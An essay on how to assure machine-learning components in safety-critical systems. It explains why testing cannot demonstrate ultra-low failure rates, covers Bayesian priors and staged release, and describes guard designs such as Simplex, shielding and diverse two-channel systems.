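Engineers say that 30,000 tests without a failure give 95 percent confidence in the bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It is easy to misread this as a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a view of how likely various failure rates were before the test, which Bayesian methods combine with the test results.

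### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The algebra is sound, so any mistake comes from its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby list what a valid statistical test requires. Testers must draw the cases at random from the operational profile and reproduce the real environment. The outcomes must be judged correctly. The future must also resemble the past, which means, among other things, that the system must not change.

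The operational profile is easy to get wrong. For example, a component might always fail in low winter sun, which makes up one real case in 5,000. If the testers worked in summer, all 30,000 tests may pass. The testers would then report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is at least twice that.

Outcomes can be hard to judge. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks a car's planned path and either allows it or intervenes. When the monitor allows a path, engineers can often tell from what happens next whether that was the right decision. When it intervenes, the car brakes, and a safe outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Someone has to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, including how other drivers might have reacted.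 If the judge misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 30,000 tests with no observed failures would support a bound of 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

The log also has to record what kind of failure occurred. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A log that only counted errors would show four, or one in 12,500 decisions. But if only 500 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed one hazard in 250. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it pessimistically.

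The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 30,000 in 50 minutes of driving, but these are not 30,000 separate tests, because successive pictures are nearly identical. Failures can also cluster over much longer periods. If a component's failures come in runs of about 1,000, with roughly one run per million tests, it fails once per 1,000 tests on average, which is ten times the rate the tester wants to exclude. It would still pass 30,000 consecutive tests about 97 percent of the time.

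*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that if an assessor allows for dependence between tests, a long enough series of successes can reduce confidence that the system meets its target. The clustered component shows how this can happen. A good component with independent failures at a rate of 1 in 20,000 would pass all 30,000 tests only 22 percent of the time, so a clean result favours the clustered component over the good one by more than four to one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor gives some weight to the possibility that the system has no faults, since a faultless system is more likely to produce a clean record than either of the other two.

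The last condition, an unchanged system, rarely holds for long because developers keep retraining their networks. Strictly, the count restarts at zero with each new version. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry over some evidence from the old version, but using them requires an argument that the change was an improvement.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

None of these difficulties rules out statistical testing when the target is modest. For a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, 3,000 good tests are enough, but some systems have far stricter targets.

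The best-known target comes from civil aviation. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights averaging 90 minutes, which leads to a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a system with exactly this failure rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They do not find the requirement unreasonable, since an aircraft has many critical systems. They also mention a safety processor for urban trains with a target of 10⁻¹² per hour.

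For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby start from the US record of a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. A driverless car ten times safer would cause one death per billion miles, which at 30 mph is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. They doubt that the public would accept even this. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although about 3,200 people die in traffic there now. If the target has to be 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers, it is at least as strict as the one for aircraft.

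To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 percent confidence, the zero-failure rule requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A Bayesian calculation puts the same difficulty in a form that is easier to remember. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, and begin with no preference among its possible values, which mathematicians represent by a uniform prior. The chance of n hours without failure is e^(−λn), so after n clean hours the probability density of λ is n·e^(−λn). The probability of surviving another t hours is then

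∫ n·e^(−λn)·e^(−λt) dλ = n/(n + t), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failing would therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 115,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini obtained this formula, then asked whether other evidence could close the gap. Suppose engineers want even odds that a system will last a million hours, and can test it for 1,000. With the simplest version of their prior, they would have to believe before testing that it had even odds of lasting 999,000 hours, so the test adds almost nothing. A development method's good record does not help much either. If a method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts, and nothing else is known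 about it, the expected chance that the next system falls short is one in twelve.

Finding and fixing faults also improves reliability less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose testers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

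Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long engineers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers reduced a program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to under 0.001 by removing bugs. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

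Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system has to act only once a day and testers can exercise it ten times a second, it would need little more than a year of testing. Such testing could suit an emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act, provided each test is that quick, but not a flight controller or a car's perception stage, which process new inputs many times a second.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation authorities accept proof that developers followed high-quality practices and do not ask for statistical evidence about design faults. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for both good production and independent checks that include statistical testing, though usually for systems that have less extreme reliability targets and are one of several layers of protection.

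Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars in 2016. As Strigini (2021) reports, they found that matching the human fatality rate with 95 percent confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 mph. This follows from the rule, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate. Showing that a car is ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles. Hardly any developer could drive that far before putting cars into commercial service, so nearly all would have to decide whether to launch without this evidence.

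### Using what engineers know beforehand

The even-odds result assumes that nobody knows anything about the system apart from its record. Engineers usually know something about how they built and checked it, and Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results. Textbook Bayesian inference, however, needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can supply these. Weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they soon learn whether they were right, whereas an expert on safety-critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

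In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only what they can defend, such as the probability that the system has no faults, and assume the worst about everything else.

Take an assessor who is 95 percent sure that a system has no faults that could cause the failure in question, and who has seen it run for n hours without failing. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would get through n hours. It would get through 11n hours with probability x^11, so the probability of 10n more clean hours is

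(0.95 + 0.05·x^11)/(0.95 + 0.05·x).

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that makes the result smallest. If x is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed the test, so passing it removes nearly all doubt. If x is close to 1, a faulty system fails so rarely that it will probably survive the next 10n hours as well. The worst case is x ≈ 0.784, where a faulty system fails about once every 4.1n hours. It has a 78 percent chance of passing the test but only a 9 percent chance of then lasting another 10n hours. For this x, the formula gives 0.9534/0.9892, or about 0.964. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading the 5 percent over several failure rates cannot produce a lower value.

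With no prior knowledge, a system that has run for n hours without failure would have only a 1/11 probability, or 9 percent, of running another 10n hours without failure. The table gives the guaranteed probabilities for other priors, calculated from the same formula.

| Prior probability of no faults | Chance of n more clean hours, at least | Chance of 10n more clean hours, at least |
|---|---|---|
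| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 48.1% | 15.7% |

Most of the 96.4 percent comes from the prior. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that a system has no faults can claim, without any testing, at least a 95 percent chance of no failures over any period. Testing mainly protects against the possibility that the system has faults and fails often. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of avionics software that is 90 percent certain to be free of faults. It might technically satisfy the aviation rule, but nobody would accept it if the other 10 percent could mean a failure on one flight in a hundred.

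A 95 percent prior probability of no faults is very hard to justify for a learned component. "No faults" means a failure probability of exactly zero, and developers usually know their network makes mistakes because they have counted them on the test set. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of evidence for such a prior, and both are hard to obtain for a learned perception component. The first is a series of similar products from the same developer that proved faultless. The second is a set of checks known to catch a high share of all faults, such as proofs of correctness, but nobody can prove a pedestrian detector correct without a specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

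*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) accepts that AI systems fail in operation and uses weaker priors, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This makes the method applicable to learned components, but how much testing it saves depends on how strong the prior is. Bishop and colleagues report that conservative Bayesian inference could reduce the 275 million miles to 69 million for an assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the target. The target was about one death per 100 million miles, so before the test driving began the assessor would need good grounds to expect no more than one death per 10 billion miles. Such grounds are hard to imagine for a car that relies on learned perception.

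### Releasing the system in stages

Operators can start with a small fleet and expand it as failure-free hours accumulate, so a new system does not have to be shown safe for a billion hours on its first day. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this approach, which they and others call bootstrapping. If a small fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, the tenfold multiplier means that 10,000 failure-free test hours are enough to begin. After a year without failures, the total is 110,000 hours, which supports 1.1 million more, so the fleet can grow elevenfold. Five such years would bring the total above a billion hours.

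Bishop and colleagues worked out the mathematics for growing fleets. They define a confidence horizon, the amount of further operation before the probability of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. Operation without mishaps extends the horizon, while a larger fleet reaches it in fewer months. A company or regulator can therefore limit production to keep the risk acceptable. They expect the approach to be easier to apply to a driverless truck in an open-face mine than to a car sold to millions of people, because the mine is a simpler environment and there is less pressure to keep changing the product.

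Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety, objects that the public bears the risk of the experiment. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that a developer exposes road users to undue risk by treating a lack of mishaps so far as permission to continue, and that phased releases of software updates have the same problem. He proposed building up from the safety case, an assurance case about safety, rather than from test mileage.

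Bloomfield and Rushby concede that people face more risk in the early years. They consider this ethically sound because the estimated risk is low enough at every stage, and later experience reduces it further. They say Koopman accepts staged release when it starts from justified prior confidence. But in his own summary of the talk, Koopman also criticises "probably perfect" bootstrapping, which seems to be the version that starts from a high probability that the system has no faults.

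This disagreement also depends on the prior. With a well-founded 95 percent prior, the total risk over all the years is at most 5 percent. Without one, failure-free mileage supports only even odds of covering the same distance again without failure, and the same odds apply each time the total doubles. Since no one has shown how to justify such a prior for a learned component, Koopman's objection seems right for driverless cars, at least where mileage is the main evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also write of risk to "early adopters", but many of the people at risk are not adopters, such as Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a self-driving test car while crossing a road.

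Failures during a staged release can at least lead to improvements. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Littlewood and Strigini were more worried about repairs, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad one can make a system. Their worry applies more strongly to neural networks, which are usually repaired by retraining.

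### Dividing the operating domain into cells

A single failure rate also hides where the failures occur. Several researchers therefore divide the operating domain into cells, estimate a failure probability pᵢ for each cell, and weight it by the share wᵢ of real use that falls in that cell:

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

A pedestrian detector might get 90 percent of its use on dry days, 7 percent on rainy days, 2.5 percent on dry nights and 0.5 percent on rainy nights. If testers draw 30,000 cases from this profile, only about 150 come from rainy nights. If all the tests pass, the overall failure rate is below 0.01 percent with 95 percent confidence, but the bound for rainy nights is 3/150, or 2 percent. The testers could instead run 7,500 tests in each of the four conditions. That would tighten the bound for rainy nights to 0.04 percent but loosen the overall bound to about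 0.036 percent, because dry days would get fewer tests.

Cells also help when the profile changes. If the company moves to a city where it rains on most nights, engineers can change the weights and keep the estimate for each cell, as long as rain affects the camera in the same way there.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, developed a method of this kind for field data collected while the component runs in shadow mode, processing real inputs without controlling anything. For each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day, the method separately estimates the component's reliability and records how much evidence supports that estimate. When it is uncertain whether it is raining, the method divides each success or failure among the possible situations in proportion to their probability. Herd and colleagues tried this on a neural network that detects people in driving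 images, and found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden.

Yi Dong, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues apply the idea to classifiers, using much smaller cells chosen so that every input in a cell should get the same label. They estimate how often the network mislabels inputs in a cell and weight the result by how often such inputs occur. The cells resemble the regions in a local robustness proof, but such a proof doesn't account for how common each region is. No one can test every cell, so the researchers have to extrapolate from the tested cells to get the overall figure.

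The calculation treats the failure probability as roughly constant within each cell. This is doubtful for large cells, since "rainy night" includes both drizzle on a lit street and a storm on an unlit one. Smaller cells make the assumption more plausible, but ten conditions with four values each give more than a million cells, and most would contain no tests.

Cells also don't cover conditions that nobody thought to list. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) offer a partial check in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. From test runs in one environment, they estimate a range for each probability of a perception error, then calculate the highest chance of an unsafe run that these ranges allow. With data from a new environment, they calculate the probability that its error rates fall inside the old ranges. The resulting guarantee combines a bound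 on the chance of an unsafe run with a degree of confidence that the bound still applies. They have demonstrated the method on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, both simpler than city traffic.

### Making rare events common in simulation

Most test miles are uneventful, so testers could save a great deal of time by simulating mainly the dangerous ones. This would produce far more failures than real driving does, but importance sampling corrects for the difference. If situation x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the simulation, each failure in that situation counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. The sum of the weighted failures divided by the number of runs is an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate, provided q(x) is above zero for every situation in which the system can fail.

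Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck once in a million miles, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1 percent of these encounters. The real rate is then one collision in 100 million miles. Testers run 20,000 simulated miles and include the encounter in half of them, so they should see about 100 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, so the estimate is 100 × 0.000002/20,000, or 10⁻⁸ per mile, which matches the real rate. The random error is about 10 percent. Ordinary driving would take 10 billion miles to produce 100 collisions, so importance sampling reduces the mileage needed by a factor of 500,000.

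The method requires an accurate estimate of how often the encounter occurs in real traffic and a full list of the dangerous situations. We assumed both in this example. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the testers think, the true rate is ten times their estimate. Suppose instead that the list omits crashes caused by the car braking for no reason, which happen once in 10 million ordinary miles. These crashes are ten times as frequent as the collisions with pedestrians, but the 10,000 ordinary miles in the simulation have only a one in a thousand chance of including one. The testers would report 10⁻⁸ per mile with a small margin of error, and the true rate would be eleven times as high.

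Adaptive stress testing can find situations that are not on the list of test scenarios. An algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the movements of other road users, and learns by trial and error to make the system fail. It is penalized for unlikely disturbances, so it looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Researchers first used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The method gives engineers concrete failures to study but no failure rate, and a search that finds no failures may have missed them.

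Shuo Feng and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They trained the simulated vehicles around a driverless car to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the vehicles learned only from the critical ones. They recorded how likely each manoeuvre was in normal traffic, which let them weight the resulting crashes to estimate the real crash rate. They also tested a real car on test tracks, with simulated vehicles added to what it perceived, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. With that improvement, 275 million miles of testing would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

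This is the most promising answer to the 1993 results, because it reduces the number of miles needed without assuming in advance that the car is safe. However, it requires evidence that the simulator is accurate, since the estimate is only as good as the model of how people drive and, for a learned perception stage, of what the cameras would record. In recent work, Salako and Muhammad cite an argument by Zhao and colleagues that testing with selected scenarios still needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop, how much risk remains, and how closely the simulation matches real driving.

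## The case for guarding it with simpler components

Proofs and failure counts are both meant to provide evidence about the learned component itself. Engineers can instead make safety depend on another component that is simple enough to assure by ordinary means. A fuse, for example, melts when the current is too high, whatever the reason, so the electrician who fits it does not have to understand the appliance.

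Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective. In their report, revised in June 2025, they assume that a learned component will fail, because nobody understands its workings well enough to show otherwise. Engineers must therefore build a guard around it that keeps its failures from hurting anyone. Industry has long handled bought-in software of unknown quality in much the same way.

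They contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, which bases assurance of the learned component on how its developers trained, tested, analysed and restricted it. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work in critical industries, European and US aviation regulators have published guidance that places learned components inside a development process with independent verification, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard along the same lines. A practical argument for this perspective is that developers have to make the learned component good even if a guard can prevent a crash, because a car is useless if its poor perception makes the guard brake every few minutes.

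Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives have merit and describe a spectrum between them that depends on how much credit a safety argument gives to the quality of the learned component. They complain that supporters of the trustworthiness end often fail to assess realistically how much harm a system could do and how much confidence is therefore needed.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for a guarded controller is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two is in control.

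The design depends on knowing when the safe controller can still rescue the machine. Let R be the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the safe controller can keep the machine out of danger from then on. At each check the monitor takes the current state s and works out Next(s), the set of all states the machine could be in by the following check, whatever the high-performance controller does in the meantime. The switching rule is

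if Next(s) ⊆ R, leave the high-performance controller in charge; otherwise, switch to the safe controller.

Suppose the machine starts in R. As long as Next(s) lies inside R, the machine will still be in R at the next check. If Next(s) extends outside R, the machine is still in R, so the safe controller can take over in time. The argument makes no assumption about the high-performance controller. An engineer could replace a neural network with a random number generator and the proof would still hold, although the safe controller would then be in control most of the time.

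The safe controller can do a simpler job than the learned one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For example, a learned controller may fly a delivery route through gusty wind, while the safe one can only hover and land and is far easier to verify. The paper also describes how a monitor can compute Next(s) during operation with a fast form of reachability analysis, the method that verifiers use for control loops. If the computed set is too large, the monitor switches too early, which reduces performance but not safety. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) lists later versions of Simplex for neural controllers and for groups of machines that each carry their own guard.

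### The last moment to brake

A car approaching a stationary obstacle gives a simple case. Let it travel at v = 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), let the brakes take t = 0.5 seconds to respond, and let them then slow the car by a = 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres.

A guard that checked continuously could wait to brake until the obstacle was 43.3 metres away. If it checks ten times a second, it has to allow for the worst the learned controller might do before the next check, such as accelerating by 3 metres per second every second. In a tenth of a second the car would cover 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, and it would then need 44.5 metres to stop. So the guard must brake if a check finds the obstacle closer than 46.5 metres.

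The result is only as accurate as its inputs. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 76.7 metres to stop. If the guard assumes a dry road and starts braking 43.3 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 14 metres per second, or 32 mph. The designer could always assume a wet road, but then on a dry day the guard would intervene 33 metres earlier than necessary and override many safe manoeuvres.

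The proof also covers only the learned controller's mistakes. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car is immediately outside R, and no switching rule can help. To rule that out, the designer has to either limit the car's speed wherever someone might step out or assume that nobody will step out.

### Guards that need no machine learning

The dependability perspective is most convincing where a guard can measure everything it needs with conventional instruments. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a permitted block of airspace, known as a geofence. An ordinary navigation system can determine the aircraft's position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. The guard has to act before the aircraft reaches the boundary, because the aircraft needs room to turn, but that distance can be calculated much like a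 braking distance. Many robots can work inside a similar virtual cage.

For unmanned aircraft, the industry standard ASTM F3269 covers this design and sets out how to bound the flight behaviour of an aircraft that contains "complex functions". Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a learned component as one of these. The usual checks on code cannot yet rule out unexpected behaviour from such a component, so monitors detect unsafe behaviour and switch to a safe alternative to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and Simplex is its best-known form.

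Shielding applies a related idea to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) explains that a shield checks each action against a safety rule and blocks or corrects actions that would break it. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never runs out of power away from its charger". Unlike Simplex, which hands control to a backup, a shield can replace a single action and let the learned controller continue.

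A warehouse robot that is d steps from its charger and has enough charge for b steps can get home whenever b ≥ d. A step away from the charger leaves it with b − 1 steps of charge at a distance of d + 1, so the shield allows that step only if b ≥ d + 2. A robot five steps from its charger may therefore move away with seven steps of charge, but not with six. Checking only b ≥ d would let the robot take a step from which it could not return. A shield can also operate during training, so the robot doesn't have to strand itself to learn the rule.

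Several groups have put guarded controllers on real aircraft. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), researchers, some from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, trained neural networks to inspect a spacecraft and demonstrated them on drones under run-time assurance. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examined the hazards of a learned autopilot for formation flight, with a guard that prevents collisions and enforces a geofence. Ancel et al. (2024) report NASA flight tests in which the guard ran independently of the drone's unassured autopilot, estimated risk during flight, and could start an emergency procedure automatically or through the pilot. A guard must also finish its calculations in time. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues analyzed how long space processors take to run learned controllers and run-time assurance (2025,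 cited in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, 2026).

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm meant to grasp space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, on matters such as collisions and where the gripper makes contact, and used monitors in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults the engineers had planted. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation conflicted with the hardware's limits.

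Demonstrations like these are good evidence that a guard can work on real machines, but they reveal little about how often it will fail. By the zero-failure rule, even 1,000 interventions without a failure would only support an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Confidence in the guard therefore has to come mainly from its simplicity and the proof that it works.

### Guards that have to perceive

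A guard on a public road needs the positions of other road users. Conventional software can check a planned manoeuvre against those positions and reject it if it would cause a collision, and engineers can verify that software. But if the positions come from a learned perception stage, the guard cannot account for a pedestrian whom that stage has missed. In Tempe, even a faultless check of Uber's planned path would have used the same wrong prediction of where the victim was going.

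Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish between assuredly guarded systems, whose guards use no machine learning, and unassuredly guarded ones, whose guards depend on it, usually for perception. A car's guard can be assured if it uses only radar and emergency braking, but such a guard reacts late and recognises few kinds of danger. A guard with learned perception could react earlier and more gently, but developers would then have to validate another neural network.

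This would matter little if the two networks failed independently, because an accident would require both to fail at once. If the main system and a separately developed guard each failed on one demand in 10,000, both would then fail together on one in 100 million.

### Why 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴ do not make 10⁻⁸

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the failures are independent, and they can generally be expected not to be, because some situations are harder than others for any system. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is hard, with low sun and a wet road, and that each system fails in 10 percent of hard situations and never in easy ones. Each then fails once in 10,000 situations overall. In a hard situation, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, even if neither affects the other. The combined failure probability is therefore 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, which is 1,000 times higher than the 10⁻⁸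 obtained by multiplying the overall rates.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula. Write θ_A and θ_B for the chances that systems A and B fail in a given situation, and p_A and p_B for their averages over all situations. Then

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when the situations that make one system more likely to fail tend to do the same to the other. In the example it is just under 10⁻⁵, which is almost all of the result. Engineers who measure each system separately learn p_A and p_B but not the covariance.

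The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. In the 1970s and 1980s some researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification. Each version had to pass 200 test inputs before the experimenters ran it on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use.

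The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and a statistical test rejected independence at the 99 percent level. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate for groups of three at 0.00004. Independent failures would have given at most 3 × 0.0007², or about 0.0000015. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer, but they were still more than 25 times as common as independence would predict.

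Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that the experiment had used casual student programming, and that a more disciplined process would have prevented most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available, and that the critics had counted identical faults without testing for independence. NASA then worked with four universities on a project whose process was closer to the one the critics recommended. Failures were not independent there either, though the average failure rate fell from 0.006 for one version to 0.0002 for three.

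Knight and Leveson also found that versions could fail on the same inputs without containing the same mistake. Sometimes the faults were in unrelated parts of the programs. Giving separate teams different tools and languages may therefore protect less than it seems to. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models have made programs cheap to write. If one model writes all the versions, shared mistakes seem more likely than when 27 students wrote them.

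The argument about hard situations also applies to neural networks, though the experiment used hand-written programs and there is no reason to expect its exact numbers to carry over. If two pedestrian detectors are trained on similar pictures, both sets of pictures will include few people in wheelchairs at night. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as happened with a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. They cite evidence that combinations of perception systems are more reliable than the individual systems, but see no feasible way to show that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion for software in general. Confirming a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸ by testing takes 300 million demands, however many separate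 systems are combined.

### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities after all, provided the guard is simple enough that it might have no faults. They had in mind the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

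Call the complex system A and the simple one B. A is the part that engineers expect to fail occasionally, which makes it comparable to a learned component, and B corresponds to the guard. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and let q_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the pair cannot fail. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The pair then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B contains a fault does not depend on which demand arrives, so A's failure on a hard demand does not make an imperfect B any more likely. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

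P(both fail) ≤ p_A × q_B.

With p_A = 10⁻³ and 99 percent confidence that B is perfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵.

Nobody knows p_A and q_B exactly, and doubts about them may be connected. If A fails during testing because the engineers misunderstood a requirement, B may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that something common to both systems causes both to fail, which gives a total of approximately C + p_A × q_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with the limit that British nuclear assessors place on such claims. The total for the example is then 2 × 10⁻⁵, and even a perfect guard would only reduce it to 10⁻⁵.

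The result is useful but limited, because the 1 percent doubt concerns the design, which every copy of the guard shares. If a company fits the guard to a million vehicles, it will most likely never fail in any of them, but there is a 1 percent chance that all of them have the fault. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement from a perfect guard to a "quasi-perfect" one, whose failures are so rare that they would make no practical difference.

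A geofence can plausibly have a high probability of perfection, because engineers can specify it precisely, prove its software correct and examine every part. A guard with a learned pedestrian detector is almost certainly imperfect, so q_B is practically 1 and the bound is practically p_A. The guard may still prevent many accidents, but the bound doesn't reflect that.

Even a simple guard can depend on something complicated. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for filtering out spikes in the readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. That software had no separately designed backup, although Airbus uses such backups elsewhere in its flight controls.

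### False alarms and missed hazards

A guard can also fail by acting when it shouldn't. Suppose a guard checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a million. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. If the car needs the guard once in 1,000 hours, there are 36 false alarms for each justified intervention, and each may cause a rear-end collision. Uber delayed its emergency braking because it feared such false alarms.

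The learned controller also has to take the guard into account. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose planner correctly finds that a manoeuvre is safe, but avoids it because the manoeuvre would trigger the emergency brake. And braking is not always safe. A train can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land.

Crude guards also miss hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US rule that will make automatic emergency braking standard on cars and light trucks by September 2029. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. One study of 5.9 million accidents with human drivers sorted them into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. San Francisco has also reported dozens of cases in which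 robotaxis obstructed emergency services, a hazard that no collision detector is designed to detect.

A guard may not need to distinguish all the categories on the long list, because a car in the last second before an accident can do little except brake or swerve, whatever the cause. This argument is reasonable for choosing the response, but the guard still has to detect that an accident is about to happen, and at an intersection the danger comes from the side.

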